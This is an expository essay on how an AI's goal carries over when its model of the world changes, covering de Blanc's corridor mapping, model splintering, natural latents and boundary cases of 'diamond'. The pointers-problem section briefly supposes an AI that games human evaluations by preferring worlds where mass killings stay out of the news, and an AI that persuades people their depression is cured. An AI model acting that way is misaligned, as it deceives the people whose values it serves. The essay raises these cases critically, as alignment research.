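| Old 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
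| Old 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each new end square maps to the old end square on the same side, and the squares next to the ends map to their old counterparts. The new middle square maps almost equally to the old second and third squares.

To see what the score measures, suppose an agent at the left end moves right. It certainly reaches the second square in the new model, and it reaches the second square in the old model too. But the reverse map sends the old model's second square to the new model's second square with a probability of only 0.715, and otherwise usually to the middle square. The prediction is therefore right with probability 0.715, which adds −ln 0.715, or about 0.34, to the score. De Blanc notes that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers the original information. This holds for the end squares, but the middle square comes back as itself with a probability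 of only 0.276.

The original goal has utilities (0, 0, 0, 1) in the old model and (0, 0, 0, 0, 1) in the new one, so the agent should stand at the new right end. De Blanc considers it slightly plausible that the agent might instead stop one step short of the new end, because the old goal square was the fourth from the left as well as the last. The sensors rule this out, because the new fourth square looks like the middle of the corridor. A map that counted it entirely as the old right end would wrongly predict that the agent sees the end there, and would incur an infinite penalty.

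Now suppose the goal had been to stand on the second square from the left, with utilities (0, 1, 0, 0). Multiplying by φ gives

$$(0,\ 1,\ 0.503,\ 0,\ 0)$$

The new second square keeps its full value, and the middle square gets about half. An agent that can walk freely will still go to the second square. The middle square's value matters when the agent can't be sure of getting there. Suppose it must choose between staying in the middle and trying a move that reaches the second square 40% of the time and otherwise leaves it at an end. Staying is worth 0.503 and moving is worth 0.4, so it stays.

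Whether it should depends on why the owner chose the second square. If the owner wanted the agent next to a light switch at the left end, the middle square might be worth nothing. No observation could show whether the middle square is "really" the old second square, though the 0.503 looks like a probability that it is. The corridor is the same when left and right are swapped, so nothing in its structure makes the middle square closer to one old square than to the other. The goal doesn't define the middle square's value, and the method fills that gap by treating the square as a gamble between the two old ones.

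### What a structural match leaves out

Hill climbing can get stuck at a *local optimum*, a map that no small change improves even though a better map exists. De Blanc's program found several, and the published map is the best of ten runs. Its score, using natural logarithms, is about 6.9, where lower is better. A map that counts the middle square entirely as the old second square can reach about 7.3, and by symmetry so can one that counts it entirely as the old third. These scores differ by less than half a point, but for the goal "second square", the published map gives the middle square half value, the second map gives it full value, and the third gives it none.

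The method also quickly becomes impractical as models grow, as de Blanc acknowledges. If each tile of a floor can be clean or dirty, a floor of 20 tiles has about a million states. Mapping a model of 21 tiles to one of 20 would take about 2.2 trillion probabilities for φ and as many again for the reverse map. The two models must also share the same sensors and actions, so the method doesn't cover an agent that gets a new camera. De Blanc leaves continuous models and time steps of different lengths for others to work out.

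A faster computer wouldn't help an agent translate its goal when states have the same structure. Suppose an agent's world has two identical rooms in which its sensors read the same, and its only action is to switch rooms. Its goal is to be in the first room. If the new model is an exact copy of the old one with different names, there are two perfect maps between the models. One sends each room to its copy, and the other swaps the rooms, which turns the goal into its opposite. De Blanc's first requirement forbids using the names to choose between the maps.

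The floor robot has a similar problem. Suppose its sensors show only whether the floor is clear, and its old model has only the states "clear" and "not clear". When it learns about the bin and the drain, both look like "clear", so the best map sends both to that state and gives both its old value of 9.25, even if the owner hates the drain.

De Blanc suggests studying how people reinterpret their own values, since they have ontological crises too. Arbital gives the example of someone who learns that everything is made of atoms and wonders whether love or people can still matter. It proposes that human desires evolved to respond to the brain's built-in representation of a person and don't automatically respond to a description of atoms. If so, the distress resembles AIXI-atomic's indifference to carbon made of protons. Many people recover without a formula, which suggests that workable rebinding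 to the new model is possible but doesn't show how to program it.

### Detecting that a goal has not carried over

De Blanc's method always returns a number, even for the middle square. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI alignment, instead tries to define when there is no single right answer. In *Model splintering formalism* (2020), a model consists of features that can take various values, a set of possible environments, and probabilities. A better model is a *refinement* of the old one if a map q connects some of its environments to all the old ones, and its probabilities, carried across by q, are at least as good as the old ones. For any new environment e that q covers, the translated reward is

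$$R^*(e) = R(q(e))$$

This is inherited value again, except in the environments that q doesn't cover. The reward carries over to those environments if there is exactly one natural way to extend it. Otherwise, it *splinters*. In one of Armstrong's examples, happiness and smiling at first always occur together, so rewarding either gives the same result. In a wider set of environments, one can occur without the other, and extending the reward to either fits all the old cases.

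In the corridor, "right end" should carry over, while "second square" could splinter because of the middle square. An agent that detected the problem could stop and ask, whereas de Blanc's agent would use 0.503. But detecting the problem depends on what counts as a natural extension, and the formalism specifies only that it should satisfy some properties of naturalness or simplicity. An agent with a mistaken idea of what is natural would find a unique answer and see no reason to ask.

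*Generalised models*, Armstrong's 2021 follow-up, measures how badly two models fit together. It allows any relation between the old and new worlds, then finds the smallest total change to the two sets of probabilities that would make them consistent under that relation. For example, suppose the old model of the floor assigns 90% to "clear", and the new one assigns 80% to "bin", 5% to "drain" and 15% to "floor". "Bin" and "drain" both leave the floor clear, so the new model's total for clear is 85%. Moving five percentage points from "floor" to the clear states in the new model would fix the mismatch. This changes two totals by 0.05 each, so the distance is 0.1. For a broad class of relations, the distance across two successive model changes is at most the sum of the separate distances, which is useful for an agent that revises its model many times. But the distance compares only probabilities,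 so it would be zero if the new model's total for clear were exactly 90%, even if the owner objected to the use of the drain.

*Examining Armstrong's category of generalized models* (2022) criticises the foundations of this project. Its author is a mathematician who works on category theory, the general study of structures and the maps between them. He or she wanted to use the formalism to prove results about splintering, but found that it doesn't specify precisely enough which maps between models are allowed. *Generalised models* lists six possible conditions on these maps, from allowing any relation to requiring an exact match.

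### Goals over features

More recent work combines translation with information about the people whose goal it is. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, represent a person's ontology as a set of features, each present to some degree in a given course of events. The person's overall evaluation is a weighted sum of these features. A *linear ontology translation* exists if each of the person's features is itself a weighted sum of the finer model's features. If Ψ is the matrix of those weights and R lists the values the person gives to the coarse features, then the values of the fine features are

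$$R_{\text{fine}} = \Psi^{\top} R$$

A goal about calories is simple to translate into a finer model. Someone who assigns −1 to each calorie implicitly assigns −4 to each gram of carbohydrate or protein and −9 to each gram of fat. A goal about winning a vote is harder to translate, because no weighted sum of individual votes equals 1 whenever there is a majority and 0 otherwise. Such a goal translates linearly only if the finer model already has a feature for winning.

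Lang and Forré prove that, even when nobody can write down the person's features, a sufficiently rich model can stand in for the person's own model if a linear translation exists that also matches what the person believes about the events they observe. The person's evaluations can then determine the goal, provided that only one goal in the richer model fits them.

In one example, a hand and a button are each on a square of a two-by-two grid, which gives sixteen states. The human evaluator wants the hand to press the button and doesn't care about the orientation of the scene. Ignoring rotations and reflections leaves only three kinds of state: hand on the button, next to it, or diagonally opposite. A model that tracks all sixteen states recovers the goal exactly if it allows only rewards that rotations and reflections leave unchanged, but if it allows any reward for pressing, the feedback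 leaves the goal somewhat ambiguous.

This supplies something de Blanc's method lacked. States with the same structure cause no trouble if the owner values them equally, but that depends on the owner, and Lang and Forré assume it in their model. They suggest using the internal representations of large AI models as the richer set of features, since other researchers have used linear methods to find many human concepts there. Their work is theoretical and doesn't test whether this succeeds.

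### Goals over computations

Kosoy and Appel reject maps from physical states to the states that a goal mentions. They object that if each hypothesis about physics comes with its own map, strange hypotheses become too simple. Once a hypothesis contains a translation from physics to paperclips, adding that the strength of electromagnetism doubles if all the paperclips are red makes it only slightly more complex, so an agent that prefers simple hypotheses would have to take it seriously. The objection has less force against de Blanc's method, which uses the two models to compute the map instead of letting each hypothesis supply its own.

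Their alternative is to attach value to the computations that physical processes carry out. A mathematical operation called the *bridge transform* takes a joint hypothesis about physics and the outputs of programs, and determines which programs the physical universe runs. Roughly, the universe runs a program if its physical state depends on the program's output. One of their examples is an agent that maximises gliders in the Game of Life, a simple simulated grid of cells that turn on and off. Gliders are small patterns that travel across the grid. Any physical process that computes the grid's evolution counts, whatever its parts are made of.

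For a diamond maximiser, the relevant computations are simulations of the physics that defines "diamond". A universe of quarks can therefore contain value for it, which AIXI-atomic's goal ruled out. But a computer simulating diamonds would also carry out these computations, so the agent could pursue its goal without making any physical diamonds. Real carbon also follows the physics of 1900 only approximately, while the formal definition requires the universe to run the exact transition rule of that physics, so someone would have to decide how close an approximation counts.

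The theory handles a change to finer states well in one respect. Looking at the world in more detail can reveal that physics runs more computations than the agent thought, but it never removes one the agent has already established. The drawback is a restriction that Kosoy and Appel call the *monotonicity principle*: discovering that the universe runs more computations can never make things worse. This makes death the worst possible outcome for an agent that values only its own experience, and for other agents nothing can be worse than the destruction of everything that matters. Kosoy and Appel find this odd, since people can imagine worlds that are worse than nothing. They considered several responses, including that the formalism is flawed and that agents should accept the consequences. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, a later post, offers new definitions that remove the requirement,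 so that an agent can treat some computations as bad.

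## Is there always a counterpart of the coarse concept in the finer model?

There isn't always a counterpart, because people can care about things that exist only in their own models. A goal about ghosts has nothing to refer to in a model without ghosts, so no formula can translate it. Other concepts, such as temperature, reappear in any model that explains the same observations. The AI alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell have proved that certain conditions guarantee this. Few everyday concepts meet those conditions exactly, and a concept that meets them approximately can still be ambiguous in unusual cases.

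### The pointers problem

A *latent variable* is a quantity in a model that nobody observes directly but that helps explain what people observe. For example, eyes register light, and the viewer infers that there is a tree. Wentworth (2020) argues in *The Pointers Problem* that what people value is mostly a function of latent variables in their own models. People want others to be happy, not just to look happy, so these values are not about sensory data. People also cared about friends and trees long before anyone had heard of molecules or quantum fields, so their values are not directly about those either.

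People may never learn the values of some of these variables. Wentworth imagines customers paying to have a plaque with names on it launched out of the solar system. If somebody removed the plaque at the last minute, the customers might never find out, but they still wouldn't have got what they wanted.

If an AI tries to serve such values by planning with the person's model, it takes on that model's errors, but if it uses a better model, the variables that the person values may not be defined there. The *pointers problem* is to find what, if anything, these variables correspond to in the world or in another model. The AI could avoid the problem by optimising the person's own estimate of how good things are, but the results would be bad. In Wentworth's example, an AI shows people pictures from possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. People rank a world low if they see news of mass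 graves, so the AI learns to prefer worlds where mass killings stay out of the news.

A reviewer of *The Pointers Problem* objects that people learn, so it would be better to represent them as spreading probability over many hypotheses than as having one fixed model. The reviewer suggests defining a person's values in a loose basic model and admitting only hypotheses that come with a map into it. Each detailed state then inherits the value of the basic state it maps to. This explains how someone can learn new physics without losing their values. But the basic model can never change. Each hypothesis also supplies its own map, an arrangement Kosoy and Appel criticise for making strange hypotheses too simple.

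### Someone who cares about ghosts

Wentworth's example of a variable with no counterpart is the happiness of ghosts. The missing counterpart seems harmless here, because if there are no ghosts, nobody has to make them happy. Abram Demski's *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021) makes the belief more important to the person who holds it. Suppose someone learns that there are no ghosts, having until then tried to please the ghosts of their ancestors and explained the importance of honesty, diligence and not murdering relatives in terms of what the ghosts want.

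Demski describes three ways they might react. They might keep their values and drop the explanation. They might drop everything they had justified by ghosts and keep only pleasures such as beauty and dancing. Or they might go through their values one by one and try to work out which they would have held anyway.

An AI that could predict the person's reaction might still not have the answer because, as Demski points out, the person may not trust that reaction and may want to know what they would conclude if they were wiser. A more accurate model of the world doesn't help the AI choose among the three reactions, since all of them are consistent with the same facts. It also matters how much depends on the belief. Without it, someone who loves their family for its own sake would lose a reason to leave out offerings and not much else.

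Demski's other example, depression, is more realistic. People talk about it as a single hidden condition that causes symptoms, but many psychologists believe it is a group of problems that reinforce each other. An AI that modelled all the links between these problems might have no variable for depression. It could still help, but Demski warns against shortcuts such as convincing people that their depression is cured or going back to the less accurate human model.

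Demski also doubts that an AI should always use the best available translation, because even the best one may be bad. Demski suggests instead that the AI use models that people believe track what they care about. For example, a patient may trust an expert psychiatrist's judgement of how depressed they are more than their own. This approach lets the AI's model improve on the human one without containing an exact copy of the concept, but it also makes the result depend on how well people can judge whether the AI deserves their trust.

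### Natural latents

Wentworth contrasts ghosts with trees. Examining one tree gives information about others, so even an alien with a very different model could notice the pattern and use it to make predictions. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) formalizes this idea.

Two agents, Alice and Bob, each have a model of the same environment. They assign the same probabilities to everything they might observe in two parts of it, X₁ and X₂, but they may explain those observations with different latent variables. Each agent's latent variable Λ must account for all the dependence between the two parts. This condition is called *mediation*:

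$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$$

A latent variable is *redundant* if either part alone is enough to work out its value:

$$\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$$

A *natural latent* satisfies both conditions. The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. Let X₁ and X₂ be the exact states of two well-separated regions, each with a great many molecules. Either region alone gives a very precise estimate of the temperature, so temperature is almost redundant. It also mediates, because someone who knows the temperature learns almost nothing about the molecules in one region by examining the other.

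The main theorem is that a mediator determines every redundant variable. Suppose Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂, and Λ′ is redundant. Then f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) both equal Λ′, so they always equal each other. Given Λ, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. Two quantities that are independent and always equal can't vary, so Λ′ has only one possible value once Λ is fixed.

If Alice wants a guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever mediator Bob uses, then by the theorem it is enough for her latent to be redundant. Redundancy is also necessary, because Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent. X₁ satisfies mediation, since someone who knows X₁ has nothing left to learn about it. Alice's latent would then have to be a function of X₁ and, by the same argument, of X₂. Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice's latent mediates, so they conclude that she has the guarantee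 if and only if her latent is natural.

Alice's own mediation condition is used only in the other direction, to ensure that her latent determines every redundant variable in Bob's model. If both agents have natural latents, each latent determines the other, so the two concepts differ only in how the agents label them.

If Alice is a person with a goal and Bob is an AI with a finer model, the function from Bob's latent to Alice's is a coarse-graining map. Bob might explain the gas by the history of every collision and have no word for temperature, but his explanation would still determine the temperature. The theorem doesn't cover De Blanc's two identical rooms, because the agent's sensors read the same in both, so "being in the first room" isn't redundant over the readings.

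The cleaning robot shows what the guarantee leaves out. Let X₁ be the state of the house in the morning and X₂ its state in the evening. Suppose dirt on the floor moves around all day but stays on the floor, and dirt in the bin or the drain stays where it is. The natural latent between morning and evening is whether the dirt is in the bin, in the drain or on the floor. "Clear" is redundant, since either state shows whether the floor is clear, so it has an exact counterpart in any model that explains how morning and evening are related. But it doesn't mediate, because even once we know the floor is clear, the morning state still tells us whether the dirt will be in the bin or the drain that evening. The theorem doesn't determine whether the bin and the drain are worth the same to the owner.

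It also doesn't give a way to find the function. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents who want to communicate would still have to work out which words refer to natural latents, and over which parts of the world.

### How much a small error allows

Real cases satisfy the conditions only approximately, so Wentworth and Lorell prove a version of the theorem that allows for errors. They measure these in bits of *entropy*, or uncertainty. The result of a fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a certain result has none. If Λ mediates to within ε_med bits, and each part leaves at most ε_red bits of uncertainty about Λ′, then

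$$H(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda) \le \varepsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\,\varepsilon_{\text{red}}$$

where the left side is the average uncertainty about Λ′ that remains for someone who knows Λ.

In their worked example, Carol has a coin whose bias, the probability of heads, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which shows whether heads or tails was more common. Then she does the same with another 1,000 flips. The flips are independent given the bias, so the bias mediates exactly. The median is nearly redundant, because the two batches usually have the same one. Someone who has seen only the second batch is left with an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the median of the first. By the theorem, someone who knows the bias has at most 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. (The true figure is about 0.041 bits.)

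All these figures are averages over possible coins. An average of 0.12 bits could mean a 1.6% chance of error for every coin, or certainty for 88% of coins and a full bit of uncertainty for the other 12%. Carol's uncertainty is concentrated. Wentworth and Lorell estimate that it comes mainly from coins with a bias within about 0.03 of one half, which make up 6% of the range. The following figures count a tie as a majority of heads.

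| Bias of the coin | Chance that 1,000 flips have a majority of heads | Uncertainty about the median (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 51% | 1.00 |
| 0.51 | 75% | 0.82 |
| 0.52 | 90% | 0.46 |
| 0.55 | 99.9% | 0.01 |
| 0.60 | almost 100% | 0.00 |

Now suppose Carol asks a machine to make a coin that "comes up mostly heads", and a larger bias takes more metal. The machine can save metal by making the coin almost fair, but then the uncertainty about whether the coin meets the request is close to one bit, about 24 times the average. As with the clear floor, the average is a poor guide to the uncertainty in the cases an optimiser chooses.

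### Noise and missing natural latents

For an exact natural latent to exist, some function of X₁ must always equal some function of X₂, and X₁ and X₂ must be independent given its value. A small amount of noise is enough to rule this out. If two sensors always report the same random bit, that bit is an exact natural latent. But if one sensor is wrong 1% of the time, every combination of readings is possible, so only a constant function of one reading can always equal a function of the other. A constant fails the second condition, because the readings are still correlated given its value.

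*Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) explains information theory's two standard measures of what two variables share. *Gács–Körner common information* is how much information someone can extract with certainty from either variable alone. *Wyner common information* is the least information a third variable needs to make the two independent. Both are one bit when the sensors always agree. With 1% noise, the Gács–Körner measure falls to zero, but Wyner's falls only to about 0.99 bits. An exact natural latent requires the two measures to be equal, and for most distributions they aren't. A sequel, *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026), calls exact natural latents "measure-zero objects".

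In practice, the theory relies on approximate natural latents, whose quality depends on the noise. With 1% noise, the first sensor's reading is a good approximate latent because the other sensor leaves only 0.08 bits of uncertainty about it. With 20% noise, the other sensor leaves 0.72 bits. A constant would be perfectly redundant, but at 20% noise it would leave 0.28 bits of dependence between the sensors unexplained.

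Observations can also be good evidence about a latent without fixing its value. For example, a thousand flips give a close estimate of a coin's bias but don't reveal it exactly. A looser definition, the *stochastic* natural latent, allows for this. It requires only that someone who has seen one part of the observations learns almost nothing more about the latent from the other part. Wentworth and Lorell wanted to prove that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists, there is also a *deterministic* one, a function of the observations, whose errors are at most a constant times larger. They published a proof with a constant of 9, but Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen found a fatal flaw in it after about 20 hours of work, as they describe in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*.

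*Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic* (Lorell, 2026) reports a new proof that covers any two observables with finitely many values. Lorell produced it in about a month with the help of AI models and checked it in the proof language Lean. The constant was 1,771, so a stochastic latent whose errors add up to 0.001 bits guarantees a deterministic one only to within 1.77 bits, which is useless for a yes-or-no concept. Lorell and others have since reduced the constant to 96, which lowers the bound in this example to 0.096 bits. They have also found that the constant must be at least 1.948, so a much better guarantee may be possible.

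### What the agents have to agree on

Alice and Bob must divide their observations into the same two parts. Suppose two cameras film a room from opposite corners, and each has a scratch on its lens. Alice compares one camera's film with the other's, and finds that both show who walked through the room but don't share the scratches. Bob compares the morning's film with the evening's, so he finds the same scratches in both, but not a person who walked through only once. Bob's latent can then explain everything the morning and evening have in common without determining who walked through the room, which may be what Alice cares about.

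The choice of parts also affects the size of the errors. One roll of a die provides little evidence about its bias, but 500 rolls give a good estimate. Wentworth and Lorell therefore recommend treating 1,000 rolls as two batches of 500 rather than as 1,000 separate observations.

Small disagreements about the observations can also cause large differences between latents. Wentworth and Lorell themselves give an example in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024). A million random bits go into a communication channel, and a million bits come out. Alice is almost sure that the output is a copy of the input, and Bob is almost sure that the two are unrelated. Each gives the other's view a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁰. Alice's natural latent is the whole message, while Bob's is empty because he thinks there is no relationship to explain. Both latents satisfy the conditions to within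 about a billionth of a bit. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between their predictions is only about 50 bits in either direction, but their latents differ by a million bits.

Some commenters doubted this was a flaw. One pointed out that a short paper about a decisive experiment can completely change how scientists model the brain, so a small amount of evidence should be able to change an agent's concepts. Another argued that Alice and Bob live in very different worlds, and that people and language models probably don't differ in this way. These are reasonable defences of natural latents as a theory of concepts, but they are less reassuring about goals, because 50 bits of evidence could leave a goal about the message with nothing to refer to.

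Wentworth and Lorell also found a partial repair. They construct a particular natural latent by *resampling*, replacing each observed part with a new random sample conditioned on the other part. In the channel example, what the two agents' resampled latents imply about the channel differs by only about 100 bits on average. They also proved a general bound, which they call mediocre because it weakens as the number of variables grows. In the online discussion of *Natural latents*, a reply to a commenter still concedes that the main theorem isn't robust to approximate agreement about observations, though it mentions other ways around the problem.

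### Concepts that people care about

The same commenter's more basic objection is that people often care about things that typical sensor readings don't come close to determining. The pointers problem starts from the same observation. A photograph of a smile doesn't determine whether the person is happy, and later observations may never reveal whether the plaque was on the spacecraft. But redundancy requires that each of two separate observations settle the matter on its own. The theorem lets X₁ and X₂ be any variables on which the agents agree, including ones that are hard to observe, such as the states of two parts of someone's brain. It is then harder to check that the agents agree.

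Temperature is also an unusually simple concept. *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, an informal introduction to the theory, calls natural latents a "fairly low-level tool" and says researchers can probably build everyday concepts, such as cars, trees and rolling, out of several natural latents over different variables. If so, a guarantee about temperature isn't enough for "tree", because someone also has to prove that the way its natural latents fit together carries over to the finer model.

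*A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) criticizes Wentworth and Lorell for reusing a few examples, such as gases, dogs, teacups and biased coins, and rarely discussing friendship, loyalty or goodness, even though alignment debates are often about concepts like these. It proposes a standard list of test cases, from a particular ball and an enclosed gas to monogamy and consciousness.

Readers suggested some concepts that may be harder to find in a finer model. Rocking chairs, stools and aeroplane seats look very different, and may have in common only that a person can sit on them. An agent that never sits would have less reason to group them together. Another reader proposed honesty. Someone who sets an ant trap deceives ants into carrying poison home, but people wouldn't normally call that person dishonest, perhaps because they don't think of ants as partners in communication. The reader worries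 that a superintelligent AI might see people in the same way. A third pointed out that calling something honest partly expresses approval of it. An agent could predict everything people do and say, including when they use the word, without sharing that approval.

### Do trained networks share human concepts?

Wentworth and Lorell expect many kinds of minds to use natural latents when these exist. A natural latent is the smallest variable that explains how two parts of the world are related, so it suits a system with limited capacity that must predict one part from the other. It is also the largest variable that either part alone determines, so it suits a system that must keep working when some of its inputs are missing. Wentworth and Lorell present both points as intuitions and don't prove them.

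Wentworth and Lorell also cite evidence that concepts converge in practice. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must have picked out most of the likely meanings beforehand. Researchers have found many features inside neural networks that people can interpret, and engineers can sometimes combine parts of separately trained networks into one that works. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that different networks come to represent the world in similar ways as they improve, which they called the *platonic representation hypothesis*. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that convergence is largely the default.

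This evidence makes it hard to believe that trained networks use entirely alien concepts. But most of these networks learned from photographs and text that people produced, at the scale of everyday human life. The similarity may therefore come from the shared data. If so, a system that learned mainly from molecular measurements could develop different concepts. Even minds in the same surroundings can categorise objects differently. A commenter on *A Test Suite for Concepts* mentions studies in which people relied more on shape and dogs more on size and texture. Systems whose concepts are very similar overall can also classify unusual cases differently.

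The theory of natural latents suggests a more specific test, which *Why Care About Natural Latents?* illustrates with a network that has learned to predict rolls of a biased die. Suppose a researcher finds a pattern of activity in the network that accounts for all the dependence between the first 100 rolls and the next 100. That pattern must encode the die's bias, though it may encode other things. If the researcher instead finds a pattern that can be determined from either set of rolls alone, it must contain no information beyond the bias, and it might contain only part of that, such as the rate of ones and twos. A pattern with both properties contains the same information as the bias, up to small errors.

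Such a test would show that the network contains the concept, and the errors would show how closely the network's version matches it on average. The researcher would have to measure the errors in rare cases separately. A network may also contain the right concept but pursue a different one, so its designers would still have to connect the goal to the right pattern.

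## Who or what decides the cases the coarse concept leaves open?

Even a concept with a good counterpart in the finer model can have *boundary cases*, fine states that the concept, as its authors understood it, neither includes nor excludes. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce described such cases in a 1902 dictionary entry, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He called a proposition vague if it is uncertain whether the speaker, had they thought of some possible state, would have regarded it as excluded or allowed, because "the speaker's habits of language were indeterminate". Removing this uncertainty requires someone to choose a sharper definition, since more information about the state would not remove it.

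### The edges of a crisp definition

Even Yudkowsky's definition of diamond, which counts carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms, has boundary cases.

Carbon-14 is one such case. Its nucleus has six protons, like any carbon atom's, but eight neutrons instead of the usual six. Someone writing the definition in 1900 knew nothing of protons or neutrons. They might have identified carbon by its chemistry, which would include carbon-14, or by its atomic weight of about 12, which would exclude it. Engineers have since made diamond from carbon-14 for a battery that could supply a little power for thousands of years, according to the UK Atomic Energy Authority's *Diamonds are forever?* (2024).

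Carbon-14 has a half-life of 5,700 years and, according to TechSpot, decays into nitrogen. The amount of diamond, as Yudkowsky defines it, falls faster than the amount of carbon, because an atom stops counting as diamond if it or any of its four neighbours decays. If a fraction p of the atoms are still carbon, and the nitrogen atoms stay in place, the fraction that count as diamond is p⁵. After a century, a crystal of pure carbon-14 would have lost 1.2% of its carbon but 5.9% of its diamond.

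Atoms on the surface of a crystal have fewer than four carbon neighbours, so the definition excludes them. These make up about one atom in two million in a cube of diamond 1 millimetre across, and about a tenth of the atoms in a cube 5 nanometres across. Most people would call the whole crystal diamond, so the definition gives a clear answer that differs from ordinary usage. It also counts one carbon atom in each molecule of neopentane, because that atom is bonded to four others, though neopentane is a gas that nobody would call diamond.

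Lonsdaleite, or hexagonal diamond, is more difficult to classify. The atoms of ordinary diamond lie in buckled layers whose pattern repeats every three layers. In lonsdaleite the pattern repeats every two, but each atom inside the crystal still has four carbon neighbours. Researchers predicted this structure in 1962 and reported finding it in a meteorite in 1967, though others argued that the find was only ordinary diamond with defects. In March 2026, physicists in China reported making millimetre-sized samples by squeezing graphite at 200,000 times atmospheric pressure (Scientific American, *Fresh claim of making elusive ‘hexagonal’ diamond is the strongest yet*). The samples were slightly harder than ordinary diamond, and the team called its paper "Bulk hexagonal diamond".

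The International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry, which standardises chemical terms, doesn't classify lonsdaleite as diamond. Its dictionary entry for *diamond* requires a cubic structure and mentions lonsdaleite separately as a "diamond-like structure".

Amorphous carbon has no regular lattice, but in some hard films nearly every atom has four bonds. Yudkowsky's definition applies to one atom at a time, so any atom in such a film counts as diamond if its four neighbours are all carbon. An atom bonded to hydrogen does not count, and some kinds of film contain a lot of hydrogen. Under IUPAC's *diamond-like carbon films*, none of these materials is diamond unless someone proves it has a full crystalline diamond lattice.

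| Case | Four carbon neighbours | IUPAC |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon-14 diamond | Counts, if "carbon" means the element | Diamond |
| Surface atoms | Don't count | No rule for single atoms |
| Lonsdaleite | Counts | Not diamond |
| Amorphous carbon with fourfold bonds | Mostly counts | Not diamond |

Both definitions are precise, but they classify lonsdaleite and amorphous carbon differently. Chemists already know how the atoms in these materials are arranged, so another measurement would not show which definition a diamond maximiser should use.

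### Chimpanzees and persons

The question of whether a chimpanzee is a person has the same form. People formed their idea of a person from whole human minds, and later learned that minds depend on parts, such as particular brain regions and abilities. Chimpanzees have some of these parts. Their brains resemble human ones but have a smaller frontal cortex, and they can plan and feel empathy but don't use recursive language, in which phrases nest inside other phrases. Scientists could agree on every such fact and still disagree about how much chimpanzees matter. If someone redefines "person" in terms of brain regions and abilities, the new definition will include or exclude chimpanzees, perhaps without anyone intending it.

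No convention settles who matters in the way that chemists' convention settles what to call diamond, and the choice has larger consequences. Stuart Armstrong argues in an interview with Daniel Filan, *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, that human rights have been fairly easy to extend because there is a clear division between humans and everything else. The most bitter disputes concern unclear cases, such as embryos and fetuses. If Neanderthals had survived in large numbers, the concept would be much harder to apply.

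### Words that partly refer to two things

Hartry Field's *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973) examines what Newtonians referred to by "mass", given that relativity has since replaced Newton's theory. They believed that a body's mass was the same for every observer, and that mass times velocity gave momentum. In relativity, no single quantity has both properties. *Proper mass* is the same for every observer, while *relativistic mass* gives momentum when multiplied by velocity but increases with speed. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Field concluded that there is no fact about which of the two quantities Newtonians referred to, and that their word partially referred to both.

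At 60% of the speed of light, relativistic mass is 25% greater than proper mass. For an airliner at 250 metres per second, the difference is less than one part in a trillion. No measurement Newtonians made could have shown which of the two quantities they meant by "mass".

*Supervaluationism*, a theory of vague words, takes a similar approach. A *sharpening* is an acceptable way of making a vague word precise. *Supervaluationism without Gaps* (2013) calls a sentence *supertrue* if it is true on every sharpening. Suppose a laboratory can spend a day making 3 grams of ordinary diamond, 5 grams of lonsdaleite or 8 grams of amorphous carbon with fourfold bonds. How much diamond it makes depends on the sharpening.

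| A day's product | Cubic crystals only | Any crystal with fourfold bonds | Any carbon with fourfold bonds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 g of ordinary diamond | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 g of lonsdaleite | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 8 g of amorphous carbon | 0 | 0 | 8 |

"A day spent on ordinary diamond produces 3 grams of diamond" is supertrue, meaning true on every sharpening. "A day spent on lonsdaleite produces 5 grams of diamond" is true on two sharpenings and false on the other. Supervaluationism classifies both sentences correctly, but an agent that wants diamond still has to decide how to spend the day.

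### Rescuing the utility function

Yudkowsky proposes a default for cases like these. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* explains it with an imaginary species that values warmth for its own sake. Its members want the world to be warm, and wouldn't be satisfied with just feeling warm. Then scientists discover that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Picturing moving particles gives nobody a pleasant feeling, so some members conclude that there is no real warmth and nothing left to value. Others conclude that warmth was always the motion of particles, and go on valuing it.

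Yudkowsky recommends that if X turns out to consist of Y, people should by default feel about Y as they felt about X. Those who despair at such a discovery have added a value judgement to the science. For example, the discovery that heat is the motion of particles shows that heat isn't a basic ingredient of physics, but it doesn't follow that only basic ingredients can be valuable.

In the harder variant, the species had lumped the heat of chilli peppers together with the heat of a fireplace and valued both as "warmth", then learned that the two are physically different. By default, each inherits the value, so there are now two valuable kinds of warmth. But learning the difference might also change how people feel about chilli, and then it is less obvious what should inherit the value.

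For carbon, the default settles the status of anything that was already in the diamonds people valued. This includes protons and neutrons, so the rule gives the common-sense answer where the diamond maximiser's original goal failed. It also includes carbon-13, a stable isotope with one extra neutron that makes up about 1% of natural carbon. But natural diamonds are at least millions of years old, so any carbon-14 they formed with decayed long ago. Engineers have since used carbon-14 to make something new that resembles those diamonds, and the rule doesn't cover it because it applies only to what the old things consist of.

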